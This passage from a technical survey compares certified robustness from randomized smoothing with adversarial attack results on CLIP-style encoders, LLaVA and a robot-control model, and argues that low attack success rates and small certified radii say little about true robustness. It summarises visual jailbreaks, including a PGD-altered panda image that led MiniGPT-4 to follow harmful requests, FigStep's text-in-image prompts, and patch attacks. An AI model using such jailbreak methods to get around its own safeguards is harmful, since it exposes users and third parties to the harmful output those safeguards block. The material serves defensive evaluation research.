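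The joint budgets are small. With an image change of up to 0.5 and three appended tokens, the method certified 38% of the examples at σ = 0.5, and with five or more tokens it certified almost none. If the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only method. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to switch the model's verdict on an unsafe prompt. Inputs that are unsafe only in combination are also rare in broader tests, making up 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in a general safety benchmark.

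The team then attacked 20 examples by directly raising the smoothed filter's probability of answering "Safe". That probability reached about 74% within the certified budget and 90% with four extra tokens, but an attack succeeds only above 99.995%. The paper defines this figure inconsistently, but only this reading fits its conclusion that no certificate failed.

Certifying one example with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 500 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but lowers the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

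## Attack results and certified radii on the same model

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket a model's true robust accuracy because a similar ordering holds for every single image. The certified radius can't be larger than the true radius, the size of the smallest harmful change, because the proof rules out every harmful change inside it. The attack distance, the size of the smallest harmful change that a given attack has found, can't be smaller than the true radius, because a harmful change of that size exists. For every image, therefore,

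certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ attack distance

The invented values below illustrate how this order applies to a whole test set. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as 0 in all three columns.

| Image | Certified radius | True radius | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With a budget of 1, the certificate covers only C, the model is robust on A and C, and the attack fails on A, B and C. Certified accuracy is 25%, true robust accuracy 50% and accuracy under attack 75%. The certificate's figure is 25 points too low and the attack's is 25 points too high, but a reader who saw only the first and last columns could not tell how much of the 50-point gap came from each.

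Targeted attacks add one more step. An answer that matches the attacker's target is also a wrong answer, provided the target isn't the correct one. On any batch of altered images, the share of target answers can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so

targeted ASR ≤ share of wrong answers under the same attack ≤ 1 − true robust accuracy ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

A certificate therefore limits every targeted attack, whatever the target. If certified accuracy at a radius is 70%, no attack within that radius can reach a targeted success rate above 30% on those images. But a low targeted success rate doesn't imply high certified accuracy, as the results with the FARE encoder showed.

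The first step in this chain holds only if both rates come from the same altered images. A targeted attack run separately from an untargeted one may break an image that the untargeted one missed. Evaluators can handle this by counting an image as broken if any of their attacks broke it, which also moves accuracy under attack closer to the true value.

### What breaks the ordering

The inequalities apply only when both sides use the same norm, model, definition of failure and test cases. A difference in norm is easy to overlook because both budgets are small numbers. For LLaVA-1.5, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows image changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.28. An attack within that budget can therefore succeed on an image whose certified ℓ2 radius is 0.75 without contradicting the certificate.

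An attack tests the robustness of the model that answers, whichever model the attacker used to compute the altered images. If the attacker computes them on the base model and the smoothed model answers, the smoothed model's accuracy on those images is still a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, though often a loose one. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) illustrate this with one photograph in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. They started with an altered image on the decision boundary of an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, and kept moving in the same direction. They had to go about 4.0 further in the ℓ2 norm before the smoothed classifier also failed. A thin region of wrong answers close to the photograph can fool the base model but not the smoothed one, because few noisy copies land in it.

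How failure is defined can matter as much as which model is tested. Xia and colleagues certified three properties for the same two encoders, each with their denoiser and correction network, at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5. The properties were that the image features keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the clean features, that the class label (one of 50 from ImageNet) stays correct, and that the best-matching caption stays correct on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions.

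| Certified result at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features stay similar | 37.2% | 56.4% |
| Class label stays correct | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| Best caption stays correct | 3.6% | 7.1% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the differences to how far the features can shift before each decision changes. A shift doesn't change a label unless it crosses a boundary between classes, whereas the captions in COCO overlap so much in meaning that a slight shift changes which one is selected.

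That can't be the whole explanation for the labels. If the label and feature radii use the same noise score S, which measures how little noise moves the features, their formulas allow an image's label radius to exceed its feature radius by at most 0.34 at σ = 0.5. A label radius of 1.0 then requires a feature radius of at least 0.66. With CLIP, only 9.2% of images have a feature radius of even 0.625, yet the team certifies the labels of 50.0% at radius 1.0. The small classification layer they trained on top of the encoder must therefore respond less to noise than the features do. A label certificate and an attack on the features would then apply to different systems, and the ordering would not hold.

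### Feature-Space Smoothing under attack

For the features themselves, Xia and colleagues used the same definition of failure for certificates and attacks, counting an image as protected while the cosine similarity stays above 0.5. They certified 2,500 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of each. They then attacked the encoders with full access to every component, using APGD to push the similarity as low as possible within an ℓ2 budget, so the attack targets the same quantity that the certificate bounds. The three encoders were CLIP, Google's SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, a smaller CLIP-style model.

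| Share of images still protected (σ = 0.5) | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at 0.25 | 94.3% | 98.1% | 74.0% |
| Certified at 0.5 | 37.2% | 56.4% | 22.0% |
| Certified at 0.75 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Under APGD at 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Under APGD at 1 | 100% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Under APGD at 2 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 30.2% |
| Under APGD at 4 | 58.2% | 45.8% | 5.0% |
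| Under APGD at 8 | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The two sets of budgets overlap only at 0.5. At that budget, the true share of protected images lies between 37.2% and 100% for CLIP, between 56.4% and 100% for SigLIP 2, and between 22.0% and 92.2% for EVA-CLIP. The lower ends are slightly optimistic because the team used no safety margin for sampling error. For the class label, the interval at the same budget is much narrower, from 72.6% to 86.8% for CLIP.

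Attack results and certified radii can't be compared beyond a radius of about 0.75, because the certificate doesn't extend further for any encoder. Certifying a radius of 4 at σ = 0.5 would require a noise score S within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. No encoder comes near that, and 10,000 noisy copies would be too few to confirm it if one did.

The distance at which half of the images lose their protection roughly measures the gap. The estimates below interpolate linearly between the two nearest measured budgets.

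| Encoder | Half certified up to | Half survive APGD up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.45 | 4.6 | about 10 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.52 | 3.8 | about 7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.38 | 1.3 | about 3.5 |

The attack budgets double each time, so the estimates in the third column are coarse, but interpolating on a logarithmic scale changes them by only about 5%. The ratios differ enough to show that the attack distance is not a fixed multiple of the certified distance. Attacks on CLIP need ten times the certified distance. The same ratio would predict that EVA-CLIP withstands attacks up to a distance of 3.8, but only a small fraction of its images withstand attacks at that distance.

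SigLIP 2 has a larger average certified radius than CLIP (0.514 against 0.455) and a higher certified share at every radius, but it survives APGD less often at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 (45.8% against 58.2% at 4). EVA-CLIP comes last on both measures. Xia and colleagues conclude that the measures are consistent, since encoders with larger certified radii also tend to survive more attacks. Their results support this for EVA-CLIP, but not for the order of CLIP and SigLIP 2.

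Chance is unlikely to explain the 12.4-point gap, which is about four times its standard error even if the team attacked only 500 images per setting. All the shares under attack are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images, although the stated total of 90,000 altered images implies 2,500. The two measures therefore agree on two of the three pairs of encoders, and they disagree on the pair that matters to a developer choosing the best encoder.

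The team also notes that the certified curve lies below the attack curve, as it must if both calculations are correct. This is a useful check for programming errors, but it isn't evidence that the certificate predicts how the encoder will do under attack.

Part of the gap comes from the proof itself. The certificate assumes the worst base encoder compatible with the noise score, and a real encoder is probably far from that. A smaller part comes from how the proof measures similarity. The smoothed features are an average of many unit-length vectors, and when these point in different directions, their average has length below 1. The proof bounds the dot product of the averaged and clean features, while the attack measures the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the length of the average. If the dot product falls to 0.45 and the average has length 0.8, the cosine is 0.56, so the image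 is still protected by the team's definition, but the proof can't show it.

The other part comes from the attack, and its size is unknown. With plain PGD, the half-way point for CLIP would have been about 13 instead of 4.6, and the ratio about 29 instead of 10. A stronger attack than APGD might shrink the ratio further.

### Sampling widens the gap from both ends

Maho and colleagues examined the gap for ordinary image classifiers. They smoothed a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.05 or 0.15, and a version trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. They ran three black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries per image. These attacks use only the predicted label to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters it. The changes they found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Attacks with so little information usually find larger changes than necessary, so the factor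 of 30 reflects the limits of the attacks at least as much as those of the certificates.

Using more noisy copies improves the certificate, but when Maho and colleagues answered the attacker's queries with 10, 50 or 100 copies, the classifier resisted all three attacks better with fewer. It did best with 10 copies, where even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of almost zero.

The explanation is that "smoothed classifier" refers to two different models. The certificate covers the ideal one, which takes the majority label over all possible noise and always gives the same answer for the same image. A deployed system draws a limited number of noisy copies, so its answer can change from one call to the next. Suppose 60% of noisy copies of an image get the label "horse" and the rest get "dog". The ideal classifier always answers "horse", but a system that draws 11 copies answers "dog" in about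 25% of calls, and one that draws 101 copies does so in about 2%.

These random answers disturb all three attacks because each uses a binary search to find the boundary, repeatedly halving the distance between an image with the old label and one with a new label. If the labels near the boundary are partly random, the search stops in the wrong place. The HopSkipJump attack then estimates the direction of the boundary from that point, so its estimate is also less accurate. The RayS attack depends least on an exact boundary point, and the number of copies affected it least.

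But random answers make the search harder without moving the ideal boundary, and an attacker who can repeat queries or use the model's gradients can average the randomness away. With fewer copies, the attack distance rises and the certified radius falls, so both become worse estimates of the ideal classifier's true radius.

Because of the randomness, an altered image may fool the system on some calls and not on others, which also makes the term "adversarial example" ambiguous. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example at level P as an image that gets a wrong label in at least a share P of calls. Raising P from 50% to 80% barely changed the results. With 11 copies, the higher level requires the attacker to go at least 0.31σ beyond the ideal boundary. At σ = 0.05, that minimum is less than 0.02, while the attacks' changes had norms above 10.

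The ambiguity also affects the ordering. An attack inside the certified radius can occasionally produce a wrong label, because the deployed system votes over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and its label sometimes differs by chance from the ideal system's. Such a success doesn't refute the certificate, which covers the ideal system. For a clean comparison, an evaluator has to draw enough copies to make these chance errors rare, or let the system abstain when the vote is close, as Cohen's procedure does.

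The noise level also affected the two measures differently. The classifier trained on noisy images had larger certified radii at σ = 0.25 than the plain ResNet-50 had at σ = 0.15. As with SigLIP 2 and CLIP, the model with the better certificate was no more robust under attack at about the same accuracy, and against RayS it did worse than the unsmoothed ResNet-50.

### Small networks with a known answer

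Measuring how much of the gap between an attack result and a certified radius comes from the attack and how much from the certificate requires the true radius, which complete verifiers can compute for very small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, by Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), compares an attack's results with exact values computed this way.

Their network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They took 10 images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, for 90 targeted problems. The attack was Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based search for the smallest change that produces the target label. The verifier, Reluplex, then checked whether any image within a given distance gets the target label. If it found one, the team lowered the upper limit for the true minimum distance,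 and if it proved there was none, they raised the lower limit. Starting with the interval between 0 and the attack's distance, they halved it until it was narrower than 0.001. From an attack distance of 0.042 this takes six checks, though each can run for a long time.

In the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 problems. On these, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. The true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the distance the attack found. The attack therefore came close to the true minimum, and in a case like this a tenfold gap between an attack and a certificate would arise almost entirely because the certified radius was too small.

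The average hides many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. On a second network, trained on attacked images, the attack overshot the minimum by 21% to 47% for several targets on one image of a 9. The search had started in the wrong direction and converged to a worse local minimum. Restarting from random points, a common remedy, did not help much. Taking a small first step towards the true minimum did help, but that requires already knowing where the minimum is.

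Exact distances also allow a fair test of a defence. On the 35 problems that Reluplex solved for both networks, training on attacked images raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose by a similar factor of 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18. The training therefore improved robustness on average and did not merely make this attack fail. But on 7 of the 35 problems, the trained network was less robust than the original, by 12.8% on average.

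These results cover only the problems that Reluplex could solve, and the unsolved ones may be those on which the attack did worst. Carlini and colleagues wrote that exact verification was then limited to networks of a few hundred units. On larger networks, the attacks of that period could be much less accurate. The paper *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that existing attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the smallest harmful change, and therefore the network's robustness.

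Neither finding transfers directly to a smoothed vision encoder. Averaging over noise makes the gradients noisy, so the search for adversarial examples is harder than on a small fixed network, and no verifier can compute the exact answer. Nobody knows how much of CLIP's tenfold gap is due to APGD and how much to the certificate.

### Tightening the certificate

A larger certified radius can also narrow the gap. Cohen's radius is the largest that the vote shares and σ alone can guarantee, so a better certificate needs either more precise estimates of the vote shares or more information about the base model. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) tried both on image classifiers in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*.

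Their first improvement concerns the full formula, which includes the runner-up's vote share. This formula requires confidence bounds for several labels at once. The usual safe method divides the allowed error α by the number of labels, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues instead look at a first small batch of noisy copies and combine the rare labels into one group. They then divide α by the number of groups, which is only three to five.

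Suppose the top label gets 45% of 10,000 votes and the runner-up 20%, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The short formula certifies nothing, because 45% is not a majority. The full formula gives a radius of about 0.15 if α is divided by 1,000 and about 0.16 if it is divided by 4. Most of the gain in this example comes from switching to the full formula, and the grouping that allows the smaller divisor adds about 6%. On ImageNet, the new method roughly matched the short formula at small radii and the full formula at large ones, so it mainly saves evaluators from having to choose between them. The study also found that some earlier procedures had divided α by only 2, which gives a larger radius but can make the stated error probability wrong.

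Delattre and colleagues say that better confidence bounds don't fully explain the gap. Their second improvement uses the base model's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance. In Cohen's worst case, the base model's output jumps from one label to the other at a flat boundary, which is impossible for a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 4, a score needs a distance of at least 0.25 to go from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.12 this is about twice the noise level, so a sudden jump describes the network poorly and the true radius must be larger than Cohen's. With σ = 1 the transition is narrow compared with the noise, and the two radii almost coincide. They also coincide if nearly all votes agree, so the method helps most on images the model is unsure about.

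In a test on CIFAR-10, the new radius gave a certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack than the standard radius did. But the team treats this curve as an approximation, not a guarantee, because they estimated the Lipschitz constant near each image by gradient ascent. Like an attack, this search can miss the worst case, and the estimated constant can then be too small and the radius too large.

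A guaranteed upper bound is easy to compute by multiplying the constants of all the layers, but for ordinary networks the result is useless.

| Network (trained with noise of σ = 0.5) | Estimate near the images | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, designed to have a small constant | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110, an ordinary network | 19 | 9.7 billion |

For LiResNet, the two are close enough that a real certificate might recover much of the improvement. For an ordinary network, and presumably for the vision encoders in VLMs, the guaranteed bound does not improve on Cohen's radius.

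The attack curve in this test was also unreliable. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they should have attacked the smoothed classifier directly or used a stronger attack than PGD, and that their figures probably overstate its robustness somewhat. Because the attack curve may be too high and the curve below it is an estimate, the two don't bracket the true accuracy. The experiment does show that ignoring the smoothness of the base model accounts for part of the gap.

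### Paired rates for a robot

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence rate and a certified rate, rather than pairing an attack with a proof, for vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The attacker may put anything into one small region of the image, for example by placing a printed patch in the scene or a misleading texture on an object. This differs from a faint change to all pixels, and neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm describes it well.

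The defence doesn't know where the patch is, so it covers parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap so that, wherever the patch lies, at least one of them hides it completely. At each decision the system takes these steps:

1. Cover the image with one mask and compute the robot's next movements.
2. Add each of the other masks in turn and compute the movements again.
3. If every second result is close enough to the first, carry out the first and mark the decision as certified.
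4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, carry out the movements from the mask that came closest and mark the decision as uncertified.

One of the second masks hides the patch, leaving the same masked image as if there had been no attack. A certified movement is therefore close to one the model would have chosen from an unattacked, partly covered image. This holds for every patch up to the maximum size, without sampling or any error probability.

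Lu and colleagues use calibration to define "close enough", because robot movements are continuous numbers that never match exactly. They first measure how much each pair of masks changes the movements in runs without an attack. They then score each further attack-free run by the smallest tolerance at which all its decisions would pass. For n such runs and a parameter α, the tolerance is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With nine runs, this is the fifth-smallest score for α = 0.5 and the largest for α = 0.1. If future runs resemble the calibration runs, a new attack-free run passes with probability at least 1 − α.

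In smoothing, α is the probability of a false certificate, and a smaller α makes certificates harder to get. *CertVLA* instead uses α for the share of harmless runs that the check may reject, and sets it to 0.5. A smaller α there increases the tolerance, which makes certificates easier to get but makes each one a weaker guarantee.

The team tested four models on simulated tasks. The defence rate is the share of attacked runs in which the robot completed its task. The certified rate counts only the successful runs in which every decision was certified. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks.

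| Model | Patch: defence | Patch: certified | Texture: defence | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (fine-tuned on masked images) | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The certified rate is never higher than the defence rate, but that is because of how the team counts, not because of the ordering above. Both rates come from the same runs against the same attack, so a certified rate of 82.5% isn't a lower bound on how often the robot would succeed against a different attack. A different patch could make more decisions fail the check, after which nothing is guaranteed. By contrast, a certified accuracy from smoothing is measured on clean images and holds for every attack within the radius.

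The certificate also covers movements, not task completion. Lu and colleagues' proof that a certified run succeeds assumes that staying close to the patch-free movements is always enough to complete the task. The certified rate leaves out certified runs that failed, so it can't show how often this assumption was violated.

The certified rates seem too high for the calibration. With α = 0.5, only about half of the attack-free runs should pass if the test runs resemble the calibration runs, unless the calibration set was very small. In every group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT passed and succeeded in 86% to 98% of the runs with patches. The calibration runs were probably more sensitive to the masks than the test runs, in which case the stated coverage doesn't apply to the test runs.

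On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch and no defence, and 6 with the defence, of which 3 were certified throughout. With so few trials, the exact 95% intervals are 26% to 88% for completion with the defence and 7% to 65% for certified completion, so the improvement from 4 to 6 could be due to chance.

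## Why the attacks tested lie outside the certified radii

Most of the VLM attacks described so far use an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, while smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. Changing each of the d pixel values by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers every change of at most R/√d per value.

The table converts the usual attack budget and a radius of 0.267, the average that Xia and colleagues certified for CLIP's image features at σ = 0.25. They used the same noise level when they attacked LLaVA.

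| Image size | Pixel values (d) | ℓ2 norm if every value changes by 16/255 | Change per value that a radius of 0.267 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 24.3 | 0.18/255 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 36.5 | 0.12/255 |

Pixel values in an ordinary image file move in whole steps of 1/255. At 224 × 224, moving every value by one step gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, so this certificate doesn't cover even the smallest ℓ∞ budget. It does cover larger changes to a few values, such as 16 steps on all 18 values of six pixels.

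The actual norm is below the maximum of 24.3 because an attack doesn't push every value to its limit. But if the changes were spread evenly between −16 and +16 steps, the norm would still be 14, more than 50 times the certified radius.

All of this assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Xia and colleagues don't state the scale for σ, but their budget of 16/255 suggests this one. Their Gaussian noise also lowered the unsmoothed LLaVA's accuracy on image classification from 92.4% to 80.4%, whereas noise with σ = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 255 would be only a quarter of a step and would hardly matter. They may instead have added the noise after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.27. The radius would then shrink to about 0.07 in ordinary pixel values, so assuming a 0 to 1 scale favours the certificate.

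### Smoothed LLaVA under attack

In their tests on full VLMs, Xia and colleagues smoothed LLaVA's vision encoder and gave the attacker full access to it, including the added denoiser and correction network. Smoothing left accuracy on unattacked images unchanged, at 92% for captions, 92.4% for classification and 54% for visual questions, but made a very large difference under attack.

| Task, attack and budget | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, smoothed | ASR, original | ASR, smoothed |
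|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, M-Attack, 16/255 | 1% | 63% | 93% | 3% |
| Captions, FOA-Attack, 16/255 | 1% | 65% | 94% | 6% |
| Visual questions, FOA-Attack, 16/255 | 22% | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Classification, FOA-Attack, 16/255 | 3.8% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 0.2% |
| Classification, FOA-Attack, 32/255 | 3.6% | 35.2% | 78.6% | 24.2% |

The 0% on visual questions is the least informative result, because the attacker's target was always the option "None of the above". This probably also explains why the FARE encoder scored 0% on the same task even though the model gave 68 wrong answers.

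The certificate cannot explain these gains. The budget of 16/255 allows a change about 90 times as large as the average certified radius at 224 × 224, and about 140 times as large at 336 × 336. For an image with the average radius, the guaranteed similarity between clean and altered features falls to zero at a distance of 0.44. To guarantee a similarity of 0.5 at a distance of 24.3, the most the budget allows at 224 × 224, the noise score S would have to be within about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of 1. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that a different attack at 16/255 would also fail.

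The tested system also uses eight noisy copies instead of the certified system's 10,000, which is too few to support a certificate. Even if the noise left the features of all eight unchanged, the lower bound for S at 99.9% confidence would be 0.42, and a positive radius requires more than 0.75. Eight is still a sensible choice for everyday use. Under M-Attack, going from one copy to eight raised the average similarity to the clean features from 0.450 to 0.590 and the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. With 64 copies, the similarity was only 0.609 and the time was 4.04 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes per image.

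An experiment by Xia and colleagues shows how loosely the ASR and the certified radius are connected. Removing the denoiser and the correction network from their defence reduced CLIP's average certified radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.267 to 0.118. Yet averaging over noise without those two parts still cut FOA-Attack's ASR on classification from 81.0% to 0.6%. Adding both parts lowered the ASR only to 0.2%, a difference of two images out of 500, though it raised accuracy under attack from 70.4% to 87.2%.

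The attacks tested may also not have been the strongest possible. FOA-Attack, which pulls the features towards those of a target image, left an average similarity of 0.60 to the clean features on the smoothed LLaVA. APGD, aimed directly at lowering the similarity on a smoothed CLIP encoder, pushed it to 0.5 or below on 99.4% of images with an ℓ2 budget of 16. That encoder had twice the noise, which should have made the attack harder, though an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Lower similarity doesn't always mean a wrong answer, however. With the same budget, a classifier built on the smoothed CLIP encoder kept an accuracy of 86.2%, against 86.8% at a budget of 0.5. That attack targeted the features, and an attack on the label itself might have done more damage.

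### The oracle method and the jailbreak images

An attack by Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) motivated the certificates of Seferis and colleagues, which use a second language model to sort answers into harmful and harmless. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda over 5,000 steps of PGD to make the model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The altered image then made MiniGPT-4 comply with many other harmful requests, including an unrelated one for instructions for murder. They found similar effects on InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

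With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), their example has a budget of 16/255 and 224 × 224 pixels, so the altered image can be up to 24.3 from the panda photograph in the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the oracle method can't certify a radius above 1.60, even if every copy gets a harmless answer. That radius is 15 times too small. It covers a change of about 1/255 to every pixel value, or of 16/255 to 650 of the 150,528 values. Seferis and colleagues also tried σ = 1.0 with up to 1,000 copies, which raises the maximum to only 2.46. Certifying a radius of 24.3 would require more than 10⁵⁰⁰ copies at σ = 0.5, or 10,000 copies at σ = 7.6, which is over seven times the range from black to white.

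Qi and colleagues also made jailbreak images without a perturbation budget, starting from random noise and letting each pixel take any value. An image of random noise is an L2 distance of about 112 from a plain grey one, so no certificate of this kind comes close to covering the distance from such an image to an ordinary photograph.

Seferis and colleagues write in their conclusion that they validated their approach by "*provably* defending against SotA [state-of-the-art] adversarial attacks". They computed a radius for each harmful request on what they call "their image", the one from the jailbreak study. If this is the unaltered photograph, the jailbreak image can lie far outside the certified radius, where the proof doesn't apply. If it is the jailbreak image itself, a certificate for "harmless" shows that most noisy copies of it get a harmless answer, and that the same holds for images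 very close to it. But the attacker can choose any image within 16/255 of the photograph, and the next one would need its own certificate. "Provably" is too strong for the attack as a whole on either reading. They prove that the majority verdict is stable under much smaller changes, provided the oracle is reliable.

A content filter could still use the method on every image it receives. The vote matters more than the radius for that purpose, because it directly estimates how often the model gives a harmless answer to noisy copies of the image.

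### Why certified radii stay small in high dimension

The noise in the LLaVA tests (σ = 0.25) typically moves a pixel value by 64 steps, four times the attack's limit of 16. An attack relies on a precise pattern across many pixels, which noise this large probably drowns out. This fits the weaker results at 32/255, where the attack can reach half the size of the noise.

The proof has to use the noise's size along a single direction rather than its total size, because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, one for each pixel value. The standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.25, so an attacker who moves the image by 24.3 in one direction shifts it by 97 standard deviations. The worst-case encoder in the proof would detect that shift every time.

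Greg Yang, Tony Duan and colleagues (2020) compared noise of different shapes in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. For the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, noise drawn uniformly from a cube gave much better certificates than Gaussian noise. For ℓ2, other kinds of ball-shaped noise did no better than Gaussian noise, though about as well. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape is a complicated polytope, but a ball gets closer to optimal as the dimension grows. Gaussian noise is therefore nearly the right choice for the budgets that VLM attacks use.

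They then proved a limit for every kind of smoothing that relies only on vote shares. They make two demands on the noise:

- *Robustness.* If a label wins a share of at least 1/2 + s of the noisy copies of an image, it must keep at least half of them for every image within a distance ε.
- *Accuracy.* For any two images at a distance of at least 1, there must be some base classifier whose vote shares on them differ by at least a fixed amount.

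If s is small enough compared with that amount, ε can be at most a constant in the ℓ2 norm and a constant divided by √d in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it shows how the ℓ∞ limit shrinks as d grows but not its value. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images divides the ℓ∞ limit by seven, and going to 336 × 336 divides it by another 1.5.

The table below shows how the two demands conflict for Gaussian noise on a 224 × 224 image. The last column compares two images that differ in one pixel value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in the other.

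| Noise level σ | Largest ℓ2 radius with 10,000 copies | The same radius per pixel value | Largest possible difference in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.5/255 | 95 points |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.1/255 | 68 points |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 2.1/255 | 38 points |
| 7.6 | 24.3 | 16/255 | 5 points |

Greg Yang and colleagues call their accuracy requirement very mild, but this is debatable for ℓ∞ because a classifier that tells horses from giraffes doesn't need to notice one changed value. Photographs of different things differ in most of their pixels and can be 100 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so an ideal classifier could distinguish them even with σ = 7.6. The theorem doesn't rule out a smoothed model that only has to separate images that differ almost everywhere.

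A VLM that reads documents has a harder task, because a few pixels can change the correct answer. Turning a printed 3 into an 8 might mean darkening 20 white pixels, which changes 60 values by 1 and gives an ℓ2 distance of 7.7. With σ = 7.6, any classifier's vote shares on the two pages can differ by at most 39 points. A larger problem is that a certified ℓ2 radius of 24.3 around either page would contain the other, so the model would have to give both pages the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 excludes the second page because no value may change by more than 16 steps. An ℓ2 ball large enough to cover the attack therefore also includes changes that should alter the model's answer.

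The theorem does not apply when evaluators use more information about the base model than its vote shares, such as the Lipschitz constant discussed earlier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists further negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. It also describes using noise that is stronger in some directions than in others to certify regions of other shapes.

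Accuracy already drops at much lower noise levels. Xia and colleagues had CLIP choose captions for photographs from COCO. Without noise, it chose the right caption for 56.1% of them.

| Noise level σ | Certified at radius 0 | Certified at 0.125 | Certified at 0.25 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 51.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 0.035 |

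Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the average radius to about a third, because the noise disturbed the features too much for the right caption to keep the highest score. For tasks with such small margins between answers, adding noise stops increasing the radius long before it covers a change of one step in every pixel value.

### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Even a perfect certificate for 16/255 would not cover attacks that make large changes to part of an image, such as patches. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 3,072 color values. If it changes them by half of their range on average, the ℓ2 norm is at least about 28, and the ℓ∞ norm is at least 0.5, or about 128/255. In the 2026 CertVLA trials, a patch reduced the number of tasks a real robot arm completed from 9 to 4 out of 10. Neither a success rate at 16/255 nor a certified ℓ2 radius covers this attack.

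The certified radii also don't cover attacks that put text in the image. The FigStep jailbreak writes the harmful request into the image as ordinary, readable text, so a model that reads better may be more exposed to it.

An attacker can also supply a completely new image, such as the pictures that Li, Cao and colleagues generated from harmful requests in their 2026 jailbreak study. Such a picture has no original to measure a distance from, and smoothing would only preserve the model's usual answer to it.

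Xia and colleagues leave ℓ∞ changes and semantic attacks, which alter an image's content, to future work. Seferis and colleagues point to versions of smoothing for other norms and for geometric changes, but acknowledge that these can't capture every attack strategy. Attack tests aren't limited in this way, because measuring a success rate requires only a set of images and a judge. An evaluator can include patches, written text and new images, but the result covers only the attacks they tried.

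## What a low attack success rate can and cannot show

When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed one. The failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack has higher power, which is the share of vulnerable images on which it succeeds. Suppose an evaluator assigns an image a probability of 1/2 of being vulnerable, and an attack with power w then fails on it. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to (1 − w)/(2 − w).

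| Power of the attack | Probability that the image is vulnerable after one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

Nobody can measure an attack's power directly, because nobody knows which images are vulnerable. A stronger attack gives an upper limit on that power, since every image it breaks is known to be vulnerable.

An evaluator who concludes from a low attack success rate (ASR) that a model is secure makes five assumptions:

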